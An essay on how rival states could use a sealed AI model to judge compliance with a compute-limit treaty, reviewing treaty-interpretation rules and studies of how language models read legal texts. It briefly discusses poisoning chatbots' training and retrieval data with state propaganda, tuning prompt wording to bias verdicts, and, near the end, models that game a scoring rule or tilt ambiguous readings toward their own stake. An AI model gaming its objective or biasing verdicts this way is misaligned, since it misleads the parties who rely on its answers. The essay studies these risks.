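Once A and B have fixed the question and the permitted answers, they have to decide what the system may read alongside A's logs. The record is everything the system may consult besides the question, including the treaty and the parties' arguments. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the Vienna rules mostly list what an interpreter must take into account and give little guidance on how to evaluate it. The choice of documents can therefore matter as much as the rules.

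Suppose A and B have built up a small archive of genuine documents related to their treaty. The question is still "Did A carry out a training run above 10²⁶ operations?" The table adds one document at a time.

| The system may read | What the new document adds | A's total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article with the limit | Only the words "training run" | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Also an annex | The declaration form includes "operations used to prepare training data" | 1.15 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
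| Also a joint statement made a year later | Generated data does not count | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Also the treaty in B's language | The term there means "training project", which could include an abandoned attempt | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Also the negotiators' minutes | Both chief delegates said that failed attempts would not count | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No |

A delegation that controlled the list of documents could choose the answer without forging anything.

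### The treaty and its annexes

Article 31(2) of the Vienna Convention defines the context in which an interpreter reads a treaty's terms. This context includes the treaty's whole text with its preamble and annexes, any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty, and any instrument that one party made and the others accepted as related to the treaty.

The annex in the table shows why the system needs all of this, since drafters often put the details that decide a case in a form or a schedule. A and B should admit the full treaty, because a system that reads only selected articles is not applying the Article 31 rule they chose. They should do so even though other articles may distract the model. For example, if it reads that a "yes" triggers sanctions, it may be less likely to answer yes. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that drafters could write much longer,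 more detailed treaties for AI agents, which can search long documents quickly, but warns that longer texts can introduce ambiguities and contradictions. A and B can leave out material that both agree has no bearing on meaning, such as a classified list of sites.

A statement made by one party should be labeled with the other parties that accepted it. For example, the American unilateral statements attached to the ABM Treaty would count as context only if the Soviet side had accepted them as related to the treaty.

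### Later agreements, practice and other law

Under Article 31(3), an interpreter also takes into account later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law that apply between them.

If A and B left out their joint statement, the system would hold A to a meaning that both states had since given up. A legislature might still want to exclude such statements if it thought diplomats were using them to amend the treaty without its consent. The Convention leaves unclear how much weight these statements carry. The International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the Convention, wrote that a later interpretive agreement "must be read into the treaty", but Zarbiyev (2024) points out that the Convention contains no such language. So an interpreter could consider the joint statement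 and still prefer the annex. A and B can prevent this by agreeing that the latest joint statement prevails.

Practice is harder to use. Suppose B declared two runs in the treaty's first year and left synthetic data out of both totals, and A did not object. This suggests that both states read the term narrowly, but A may have stayed silent because it didn't know what B had left out. Practice is also hard to authenticate. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that states can keep the certified treaty text in a protected store, while evidence of practice is spread over many digital sources that someone could fake or corrupt. A and B could limit the system to practice they enter in a joint register of declarations and objections. The system would then miss any practice that neither entered, and each state would choose its entries with a future dispute in mind.

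The category of other relevant law has no obvious limit. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that an AI agent might have to search a huge body of treaties and cases. The paper suggests that the agent could consult one other area of law at a time, perhaps picked at random, and stop when it finds guidance. That may be good enough for an agent making thousands of routine decisions. In a single verdict between rivals, the random pick could decide who wins, so A and B should list the treaties the system may use. The drawback is that the system couldn't use a helpful treaty they forgot to list.

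### Negotiating papers

Article 32 makes negotiating papers a supplementary source. An interpreter may use them to confirm the meaning that Article 31 produces, and to determine the meaning when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

The minutes in the table are the most useful kind, because both chief delegates took the same view of abandoned attempts. Most negotiating papers are less helpful because they include failed proposals, and a deleted phrase may mean either that the other side refused it or that everyone thought it unnecessary. They can also be hard to find. *Treaty-Following AI* describes them as often scattered across conference records, and as entirely inaccessible for almost all agreements sponsored by the Council of Europe. A and B could avoid this by agreeing on a single set of minutes when they sign.

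A human judge who has read the minutes cannot easily forget them when deciding whether the text is clear on its own. A model that keeps no memory between runs can avoid this problem, because the environment can run it first without the minutes, and again with them only if the first result is "wording unclear". However, the first run may be confidently wrong, and the model would then never read the minutes. A lawyer using them to confirm a meaning might notice the mistake. The parties could instead run the model with and without the minutes every time and treat a disagreement as unclear wording, which would be safer but would produce fewer definite answers.

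### Texts in two languages

When a treaty has authentic texts in two languages, Article 33 gives them equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails. The interpreter presumes that each term means the same in both. If the texts appear to differ, the interpreter first applies Articles 31 and 32. If that does not remove the difference, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

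For A and B, the minutes resolve the difference between the two texts by excluding failed attempts. Without the minutes, the system would rely on the treaty's purpose, which would probably keep the abandoned attempt out of the total, as in the earlier example. A system that had only the text in B's language would see no difference to resolve and could easily answer yes.

Admitting the text in only one language is simpler, but it gives one state's wording authority over the other's. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open whether several authentic texts would make AI agents' readings diverge or make them more stable, since an agent could use one text to clarify another. The result may depend partly on how well the model reads each language. If A and B admit both texts, they should expect more reports of unclear wording, including some about differences between the texts that the diplomats had not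 noticed.

### What a sealed system cannot look up

A sealed system has only what the parties loaded. It can't ask for a missing document, as a lawyer could, or keep up with new agreements through frequent retraining or access to databases, as the agents in *Treaty-Following AI* would. Suppose A and B seal the record in January, sign their joint statement in March, and run the system in June. The system doesn't have the statement, so it counts the synthetic data because of the annex and answers yes. That answer is faithful to the record but wrong under the treaty as it stands in June.

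Either state could add any document that both have signed, up to a fixed date, after which the session would start whether or not both were satisfied. This would be better than requiring both states to certify before each session that the record is complete, because A could use that requirement to delay an inspection indefinitely by insisting that something was missing.

The system also cannot ask the negotiators what they meant, so it fills any gap in the record from its training data, which neither party chose. A current model may well have learned from the European Commission's guidelines and from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which count training compute differently. Neither text binds A and B unless they have adopted it, but either could influence what the model takes "training run" to mean if the record doesn't cover synthetic data.

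### Private negotiating notes

Each state probably has notes from its own delegation that the other cannot check. A sealed system could read both sets without disclosing either, which makes it tempting to admit them. It might find a shared intent that is missing from the official minutes. If, after the same meeting, delegates from A and B each reported home that failed attempts would not count, their reports would be strong evidence, since neither side had seen the other's.

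A could write a convenient note after the dispute begins. To prevent this, the states could exchange a hash of each complete archive on the day they sign. To match the hash, a state would later have to supply its whole archive, including the notes that hurt its case. A match would prove that the notes existed at signing, but not that they were honest. A delegation that knew about the arrangement might write its notes with the future reader in mind.

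A reasonable rule would let a private note count against the state that supplied it, or in that state's favour if the other archive independently confirms it. Under that rule both states may decide to supply nothing, which would leave them no worse off than with the official minutes alone.

### Contaminated sources

A model may also give commentary on international law more weight than the views of the governments whose agreement makes the law. Deeks and Hollis (2025), in *Large Language Models and International Law*, suggest that models' answers depend more on the volume of their training data than on its origins. States' views carry the most legal authority, but campaign groups and scholars publish much more.

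Deeks and Hollis put questions about customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, to ChatGPT and Meta AI. Both models handled well-established rules competently. ChatGPT also listed ten states of the Global South as supporting a rule that makes states responsible for armed groups and others they control. When asked for sources, it cited a single report for all ten states, on the equality of LGBT people in Africa. The report mentioned "effective control" once and had no evidence of what any of the ten states thought about the rule.

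This example shows that a model can make a confident legal claim without proper evidence, but not that volume was the cause. Deeks and Hollis acknowledge they lack the data to prove their hypothesis. But if they are right, states have a reason to publish large amounts of favourable commentary for models to learn from.

There is already some evidence of mass publication aimed at AI systems, though it concerns political news, not law. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material and have few human readers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They also wrote that 3.6 million articles from 2024 were now "incorporated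 in the outputs of Western AI systems".

That last claim goes further than its source. The figure is an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, of how many articles the network publishes in a year. The project extrapolated it from a sample and called it a likely underestimate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The figure doesn't measure how much any model absorbed, and the project's announcement said only that the material was likely reaching training data. Pulse Z reports a different estimate, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or roughly 2.2 million in the year, rising to as many as 23,000 a day in May 2025.

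The Decoder gives the full results behind the 33% figure. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of cases, correctly identified them as disinformation in 48.2%, and gave inconclusive answers in the rest. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. The paper's researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating them from two countries. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claims and 34 (8%) cited the network. The citations came almost entirely from narrow prompts on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered, which the researchers call data voids. They concluded that these gaps explained the results better than deliberate manipulation did.

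Both explanations can be true, because a state can aim its material at subjects that few reliable sources cover. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. The counting rules of a new treaty between A and B would be such a subject, so even a small amount of one-sided commentary could make up most of what a model learned about them.

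However, the chatbots in the April test were connected to search engines, and NewsGuard described the network as infiltrating "retrieved data". Both tests therefore reveal little about a sealed system, which cannot search. A more recent paper, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), concludes from six studies that government control of the media already affects models through their training data. Its comparison across countries is only correlational. But the researchers also trained a model further on media coordinated by the Chinese state, and it became more favourable to the Chinese government, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026).

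Li and colleagues measured the share of state media in FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training models. State media made up 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual collection. Among the English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent publishers that began blocking crawlers. One-sided material can therefore make up a larger share of training data even if nobody publishes more of it.

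### What a closed record can and cannot fix

A and B can reduce the danger with a closed record, a fixed set of authenticated documents that is the system's only permitted source for the law between them. Each state can check the documents by their hashes, and nobody can flood the record with commentary later. *Treaty-Following AI* similarly suggests that agents rely only on authenticated records of how states have applied the treaty.

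The model keeps what it learned in training even when the record is closed. The parties would not want to remove all of it, because Article 31(1) calls for the ordinary meaning of words, which the model learned from the same data. They can instruct the model to use its training for language and the record for law, but they can't easily verify that it keeps the two apart. A full definition helps more. If A and B define "training run" so completely that they could replace it with an invented word, outside commentary can affect the answer much less.

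Developers can also filter the training data. *TildeOpen LLM (2026)* describes how the developers of a multilingual model tried to filter out Russian state propaganda, which they believed no language model developer had done before. They singled out Russian because they judged that media in the other languages expressed a range of views. A rival state would probably dispute that judgement. A and B would therefore have to agree on what counts as propaganda, which could be harder than agreeing on what counts as a training run.

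### How the inspected party describes its work

Authentication can show that A's logs are genuine, but A still chooses the words in them. Under the second version of the agreed question, A's total is 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations and the answer is yes. If A's engineers had labelled the reinforcement learning job an "evaluation run", a model that accepted the label would leave out 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The total would then be exactly 1.00 × 10²⁶, and the model would answer no because that is not above the limit.

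The engineers need not have been lying, because reinforcement learning and evaluation both involve scoring a model's outputs. Unlike evaluation, though, reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the model's parameters.

Experiments on territorial disputes show that a model can be influenced by the material it consults as well as by its training. When Li and colleagues had models consult a country's state media before answering, the answers shifted toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. News articles argue a case much more openly than a job label does, so A and B cannot use these experiments to estimate how large the effect of a label would be.

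One remedy is to replace the label with a neutral description of what the job did, such as "Job 2 used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and changed the model's parameters." A program could produce much of this description from machine records, for example by comparing the parameters before and after the job. The parties would still have to choose the terms, and choosing between "changed the parameters" and "contributed to capability" would reopen their dispute over synthetic data.

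Neutral descriptions also lose information. The system may need the engineers' notes to find out what they did with generated data, or why they divided a job. A and B could keep the notes and instruct the system to treat every label as a claim by A that counts only if other records support it. But the system would then answer "evidence insufficient" more often, including when A's labels were accurate.

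### Written arguments from both sides

Excluding all argument favours A, because the system must read A's logs, including A's descriptions, while B would have no chance to challenge them. Written submissions give B that chance, though B has to argue about logs it cannot see.

The parties could deal with this by separating arguments about meaning from arguments about facts. They would exchange their arguments about meaning openly before the system receives A's logs, so each could reply to the other. A would then submit its account of the facts in secret, and B would submit tests for the system to apply, such as "Count any job that changed the parameters, whatever its name." B would have to anticipate A's explanations, and a very specific list of tests might reveal what B's intelligence services know about A's projects.

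An equal limit on length would stop either state from winning by submitting more text, which is a sensible precaution if Deeks and Hollis are right. But it would not guarantee a fair hearing, because A can make a misleading claim in one sentence that B needs a page to rebut. Equal space can also make a weak reading look as credible as a strong one. This would help A most under the rule that requires a breach under every reasonable reading.

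Only the joint commission should write the system's instructions, partly because the states should not be able to redefine its task in their submissions. *Large Language Models and the Treaty Interpretation Game*, from the American Society of International Law, describes a test in which ChatGPT had to decide whether microscopic animals from a crashed spacecraft were "harmful contamination" of the Moon under the Outer Space Treaty. When asked to interpret the treaty as an international lawyer, ChatGPT gave a competent but unremarkable analysis. Its output changed when the prompt presented the Vienna rules as cards in a game of persuasion.

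A jointly appointed editor could also rewrite both submissions in the same plain style, so that the better writer has less of an advantage. But the editor might accidentally weaken one side's best point, and would have to see A's secrets to edit A's account of the facts. A second model could edit that account inside the sealed environment, but B would then have to trust two models to read A's words correctly.

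## Choosing the model: what tests show about how language models read rules

A and B have agreed on a question, a list of permitted answers and a record, and now need a model to read them. They can learn something from experiments in which researchers gave language models a rule and some facts, then compared the models' answers with each other or with people's. None of these experiments used a real treaty question with secret evidence. Most used insurance policies, court cases or political opinions. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), one of the newest, relies on published opinions of the US Supreme Court.

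Many of the models tested are also old, such as GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024). Their results show what can go wrong when a model reads rules and how to detect it, but not how often a model from late 2026 would go wrong.

### The same question in other words

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, considered whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. The dictionaries disagreed, so he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word and found the answer sensible. The court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom argued in a separate opinion that models train on such varied writing that they can predict how ordinary people use words.

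Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that idea on 138 invented insurance claims. In an earlier study, more than 1,300 Americans had said whether each claimant was covered. Purushothama and colleagues put every claim to 15 models in nine forms, including these:

- whether John is covered, "yes or no";
- the same question with "no or yes";
- whether John is *not* covered;
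- whether the model agrees, or disagrees, that John is covered;
- a choice between "A. John is covered" and "B. John is not covered", in either order.

The policy and the facts stayed the same, so a reliable reader would have reached the same result all nine times. This happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim. One change was to ask for agreement with "John is not covered" instead of "John is covered". With that change, the share of claims that Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, judged to be covered shifted by 44 percentage points, and the share for the version Meta had trained to follow instructions shifted by 46 points.

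The figure of 9 in 2,070 makes the models look worse than they were, because one dissenting answer in nine breaks unanimity. One form asks whether the model disagrees that John is not covered, a question Purushothama and colleagues accept is hard for people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same result in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 claims. But even without the four most troublesome forms, the models were unanimous only a third of the time. The people in the comparison answered only one form of the question, so nobody knows how much rewording would have changed their answers.

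The legal scholar Jonathan Choi used more natural variations. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's article, and found that several models' answers depended considerably on the wording. Some paraphrases also changed the content, so a different answer may occasionally have been right. The nine fixed forms avoid that problem but cover only insurance. Instability appeared in both tests despite their different weaknesses, so the result is fairly secure for models of that generation.

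Petersen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with new human answers, fewer forms of the question and a newer model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Rewording had relatively little effect when GPT-5 worked through the problem before answering, though its answers still did not match people's closely. *Speaking of Language* (2026), which describes work from the same research group, reports that leading models can still give an implausible answer when they must choose between yes and no. It recommends using them at most to generate arguments for a human judge to evaluate. A and B cannot follow that advice, because no human judge may see the logs.

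Either state can bias an agreed question while negotiating its wording. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on a chatbot's answers about legal meaning. They set out to get the opposite answers by slightly editing Newsom's prompts, and succeeded. If A's delegation knows which model will read the question, it can try hundreds of harmless-looking phrasings on its own copy and propose the one that most often clears A. B can do the same with the opposite aim. The states can make this harder by signing the question before they choose the model. They should also avoid negatives, since "Did A stay within the limit?" and "Did A exceed the limit?" depend on the same fact but may get different verdicts.

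### Agreement with human readers

A model can be stable and still interpret rules badly. In the insurance test, six of the 15 models each gave the same answer to about 92% or more of the 138 claims, and three of those gave it to every claim. Purushothama and colleagues compare them to stopped clocks. They would look perfectly consistent in a test that only repeated the same question.

GPT-4 came closest to the human majority, matching it 83% of the time. That figure is generous, because the researchers used the human answers to set the boundary between yes and no. A program that always answered "covered" would have scored 61%.

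Martínez compared GPT-4 with lay readers on issues from decided American court cases. It agreed with the majority of readers on 78% of the issues, and on 83% of those where the majority was clear. He concluded that models can track lay readers' judgments at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a tool that is wrong one time in six defeats its purpose. Martínez may be right about a judge who wants a cheap substitute for a survey, but the stricter view is better for A and B, because one verdict could set off a crisis and nobody outside could review it.

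GPT-4 misjudged an insurance claim under a policy that covers damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". The policyholder, Belinda, fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover. The prompt told readers to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". A bathtub is an internal source, so GPT-4 may have focused on that phrase and overlooked that paint is not water. Similarly, telling the sealed system to think hard about "training run" could make it overlook another element, such as whether A is responsible for the job.

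Other results are more favourable. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o simulate 2,835 people with realistic demographic profiles and asked them the questions from a 2020 survey on the meaning of "vehicle". Their answers showed no statistically significant difference from those of the real participants. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that there is no difference, and the survey could have been in the model's training data, a risk Kruse discusses. Kruse also proposes a bot with a locked prompt. This would stop a party from choosing a wording that favours it, but it would also preserve any error that the prompt causes.

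Purushothama and colleagues suggest why training on so much text does not make a model a reliable authority on meaning. Using a word well and explaining its meaning are different skills. When a model explains a word, it probably draws on what people say about language in dictionaries, textbooks and forum discussions, rather than on how people use the word. If they are right, a model asked about "training run" will tend to repeat published definitions and may miss how engineers use the term.

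All these scores use ordinary readers as the standard, but A and B also want the system to respect what their own delegations meant. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) comes closer to this by masking terms in contracts and using the hidden term as the right answer.

### Recognising that a text is unclear

To answer "wording unclear" when that is the right answer, the model has to notice that a text has more than one reasonable meaning.

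Jonathan Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could judge if a legal text is ambiguous. (Scher is a law student, not the Scher who worked on MIRI's draft treaty.) He took texts from eight US appeals court cases and measured the probability the model assigned to "ambiguous" or "unambiguous". The model disagreed with the court half the time, as random guessing would on average. Eight cases are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the court's view is an uncertain standard. As Scher notes, Justice Kavanaugh has written that judges differ over how clear a text must be before they call it unambiguous.

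*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a related concern about legal interpretation. If a model gives a contested word a single confident meaning, the people affected lose the chance to argue about it. The model can avoid this if it is allowed to answer that the wording is unclear, but only if its threshold for "unclear" is roughly the same as the parties'. An instruction to "report any ambiguity" will not ensure that. A and B would have to agree on several examples of clear wording and several of unclear wording, and give them to the model.

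Vague terms need a different kind of test, since they have no single right answer. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares the full range of people's answers with the range of models' answers about what amount is "reasonable" in 25 legal situations, such as how many days a business may take to accept a contract that sets no deadline. A and B could learn more from that comparison than from a score. Suppose they ask experts how long a training job must stand idle before it counts as abandoned, and the replies run from a week to a year. A model that always answers "30 days" would be close to the middle of the range, but its answers wouldn't show how much the experts disagree.

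### What repetition can cure

In a panel discussion on Harvard Law School's website, one speaker concluded that models fail an "ordinary reader test" because of the "inherently random and arbitrary choices within their design". Randomness and arbitrariness are different problems. Random variation makes the same model give different answers to the same prompt, and A and B can reduce its effect by running the model many times. An arbitrary choice that biases every run in the same direction is a systematic error, which repeating the question doesn't reduce.

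A model's answers can vary at random because it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found low agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt when models rated pieces of text. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave a summary of a legal case to commercial models that reason before answering, and asked who should win. Those models' answers also varied between repeated runs.

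Operators can turn off random sampling so that the model always picks the most likely word. The model then gives the same answer every time, but *Rating Roulette* found that its ratings agreed less well with human ratings. This setting hides the model's uncertainty without reducing it. A model that would answer yes in 51% of runs with sampling now answers yes in all of them.

A majority vote works better, as long as the model is right more often than not. Suppose the correct reading of the treaty counts synthetic data, and each run is independent of the others:

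| Chance that one run is right | Chance that a majority of 9 runs is right | Chance that a majority of 101 runs is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 40% | 27% | 2% |

Asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer makes a model that is usually right almost always right, but it also makes one that is wrong slightly more often than right almost always wrong. A and B cannot tell from the vote which kind of model they have. The vote is still worth holding, and it doesn't compromise secrecy, because the sealed environment can count the votes internally and release only the winning answer.

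Sensitivity to wording creates a systematic error for A and B, because they will sign one wording and it will affect the model the same way on every run. The errors look random to a researcher who tries nine forms of a question, because they go in different directions. Purushothama and colleagues read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of sampling answers, so random sampling cannot explain the inconsistency they found. The parties could reduce the error from wording by agreeing on several equivalent wordings and having the system take a vote across them, though they would have to be certain that the wordings were equivalent.

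Another of Newsom's experiments shows that agreement between runs may prove little. A robber had held a cashier at gunpoint, and the court had to decide whether he had "physically restrained" the victim. According to Scher, Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase meant. The definitions varied slightly but consistently required bodily contact or a physical device. The court nevertheless held that the gun was enough, and Newsom agreed. The thirty answers would therefore have misled anyone who used them to predict the ruling, although the models may have been right about ordinary usage, since a court can have other reasons for its reading.

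*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* illustrates the same problem with numbers instead of definitions. It compares the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional criminal cases with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. The researchers had to measure accuracy separately, against the judges' average. A and B will have no such average to compare with, so consistent answers from a model would not show them that it is correct.

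### Text, purpose and sympathy

Under Article 31, ordinary meaning and purpose give opposite answers about whether A's logs are within the limit. If a model consistently favored one over the other, that preference would decide the case for every state it inspected.

The closest experiment set legal precedent against sympathy for a defendant. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

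Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. The judges' decisions shifted somewhat with how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The sample of judges was small. If each judge decided only one of the four versions, each version had fewer than eight judges on average.

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a second experiment, in which AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). He reported that the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. "The AI was a formalist," he said of the war-crimes case, meaning that it followed the legal rule and ignored everything else. He attributes this to training, because models learn from judicial opinions,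 which present decisions as the product of rules and leave out what else influenced the judges.

Posner thinks this rigidity counts against AI judges, because law students reason in the same way and people don't want students as judges. Rival states have some reason to want rigidity, since B does not want A acquitted just because the engineers' notes make A's laboratory sound sympathetic. But a strict formalist might also accept it if A split one training job into two, each just below the limit.

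The experiments do not show whether a model that disregards sympathy for a defendant would also disregard a treaty's purpose. Unlike sympathy, purpose is part of the law under Article 31, so a model that reliably follows rules might give it full weight. The war-crimes appeal cannot settle this, because GPT-4o never had to choose between a text and its purpose. A and B would do better to state in their interpretive rule which takes priority.

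Posner's models performed better than those that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports an average of 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners were disappointed even with routine statutory interpretation, and one comment on the answers was "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The exam required complete legal writing, which is harder than picking the applicable law. The sealed system's task is somewhere between the two, because it releases only one word but has to combine definitions, exclusions and facts to reach it.

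Exclusions can be difficult to interpret when they are stacked. A and B might agree that synthetic data counts unless it is public, but that public data still counts if A published it to stay below the limit. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules of this kind from construction insurance. GPT-5.3 handled absolute exclusions and simple exceptions but got 4 of the 11 scenarios wrong. GPT-5.4 got all 11 right, even when instructed to put little effort into reasoning.

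This suggests that newer models may be overcoming the weakness, but 11 scenarios are too few to establish it. The statistical ranges for the two models overlap, from 35% to 85% for GPT-5.3 and from 74% to 100% for GPT-5.4. Corrections to the paper are another reason for caution. An earlier version gave GPT-5.3 a score of 3 out of 11 because of a fault in the testing software. Fixing the fault changed the score by four scenarios, which is as large as the current gap between the two models. The paper also withdrew a claim that GPT-5.4 failed four scenarios at low effort, because nobody could reproduce it.

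### One rule and several models

The insurance test is also good evidence that models differ, since all 15 were given the same policies. The table shows how many of the 138 claims each of three models classified as covered when asked the plain yes-or-no question, before and after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is the stage of training in which developers teach a model to carry out requests.

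| Model | Covered before instruction tuning | Covered after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 80 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 39 | 131 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70 | 53 |

GPT-4 found 77 covered, and a majority of people found 84 covered. All three models in the table are small and out of date, so the size of the swings is weak evidence about a current system. The direction of the swings is more informative, because further training made one model reject every claim and another accept nearly all of them, although none of that training was specifically about insurance policies. Nobody could have predicted this effect from a description of the training.

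A and B should therefore agree on one exact version of a model and keep it. A treaty that called for "the latest version" would let the developer change the interpretation with a routine update, without either state noticing. Attestation can enforce the use of the agreed version. But in three years, that version may be much worse at reading A's logs than a model that A or B could download for free.

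Frontier models also disagree, according to *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). A model specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which two principles for model behavior conflict, and collected responses from twelve frontier models. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers attribute these problems to contradictory principles, rules too coarse to separate good answers from bad ones, and wording open to several interpretations. They also found that models from different developers had consistently different priorities, even when their training had similar goals.

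This is only indirect evidence about reading a treaty, because the models had to act on conflicting values, not apply a definition to a set of logs. But it suggests that the delegations could use disagreement among models to test the treaty's wording. If several models disagree about whether A's synthetic data belongs to the run, the wording probably needs work. The delegations can run this test on invented logs before either side has secrets at stake.

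Unanimity is weaker evidence, because models learn from much of the same text and can share a mistake. Let each model's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two models' errors. The average of n models then has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If ρ is 0.5, averaging nine models reduces the variance to about 0.56σ², and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5σ². Models from A, B and a third country might have less correlated errors than models from one company, but each state would then suspect one of the models of favoring the other state.

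### The language of the prompt and the states involved

A and B's treaty has two authentic texts in different languages, so they may have to put the question to the model in both. The model might give a different answer in each language for reasons unrelated to the texts.

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (September 2026) presented the same statements about the war in Ukraine to three models in many languages. The models were not told to speak for any country, but the language changed how far they agreed with each side's statements. The pattern was broadly similar in all three models and remained when the researchers removed individual pairs of statements, so it did not depend on one badly translated sentence. The researchers suggest that states' information campaigns may shape the text available in a language, and that models absorb the balance of views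 in that text. If so, a third language is not automatically neutral, because both sides' narratives may have spread into it unequally.

In an earlier test, however, changing the language seldom changed a model's position. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) measured four models' opinions about various countries in English, Chinese, Russian and French. The two results are compatible because the September paper measured how far models agreed with statements about a current war, while the earlier one measured whether a model switched its view of a country. The September paper is more recent and covers more languages, so A and B should plan for a language effect.

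Getting the same result in every language would not prove that a model is neutral. The 2025 test found that the models' preferences themselves were stable. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), which looks at disputes in East Asia, distinguishes "model bias" from "inference bias". Model bias comes from the language in which a model did most of its training, and might lead it to favour A whatever language B uses. Inference bias comes from the language of the question, and might lead the model to favour the state whose language it is reading.

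A and B can detect inference bias by running the question in both languages and comparing the answers. They would have to swap the states' names to find model bias. Both biases are systematic, so repeating the question a hundred times in one language would reveal neither.

Translation complicates the comparison. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) put questions about international disputes to models in the languages of the countries involved, such as Turkish and Greek for the dispute over islands in the Aegean. The researchers machine-translated the prompts, translated the replies back into English and had a language model identify the stance. Any of these steps could alter the wording and make a model's stance appear to change. A and B have an advantage because diplomats will have negotiated both versions of their question word by word.

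Assigning blame for a war is also far more political than deciding which log entries belong to a training run, so the leaning may be much smaller in a technical case. But the evidence could bring it back, because A's engineers write their notes in A's language. Replacing the names with "State 1" and "State 2" would therefore not hide which state the model was inspecting. Translating the notes into a third language would hide it better, but would introduce errors in exactly the passages where the engineers explain what a job was for.

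### A reader with nothing to gain

People tend to find a text clear when they like what it seems to require. Scher quotes the legal scholar Ward Farnsworth's warning that judgements about ambiguity are "easily biased by strong policy preferences". None of the experiments on models described here gave the model a stake in its reading, so they do not measure how much a stake would distort it. Developers know from training that a model rewarded for a high score can satisfy the wording of the scoring rule while defeating its purpose, just as A does when it splits a training job in two.

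A model's stake in the outcome would do the most damage when the rule has more than one reasonable reading, because the bias is hardest to see there. If A had clearly used 3 × 10²⁶ operations in one job, a biased model would have to misstate a number to clear A. With the four entries in A's actual logs, it would only have to choose one reasonable reading over another. A small shift can change the verdict, as in the earlier example of weighted readings, and no reviewer could call it an error. A sealed system releases no reasons, and Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are its real ones anyway.

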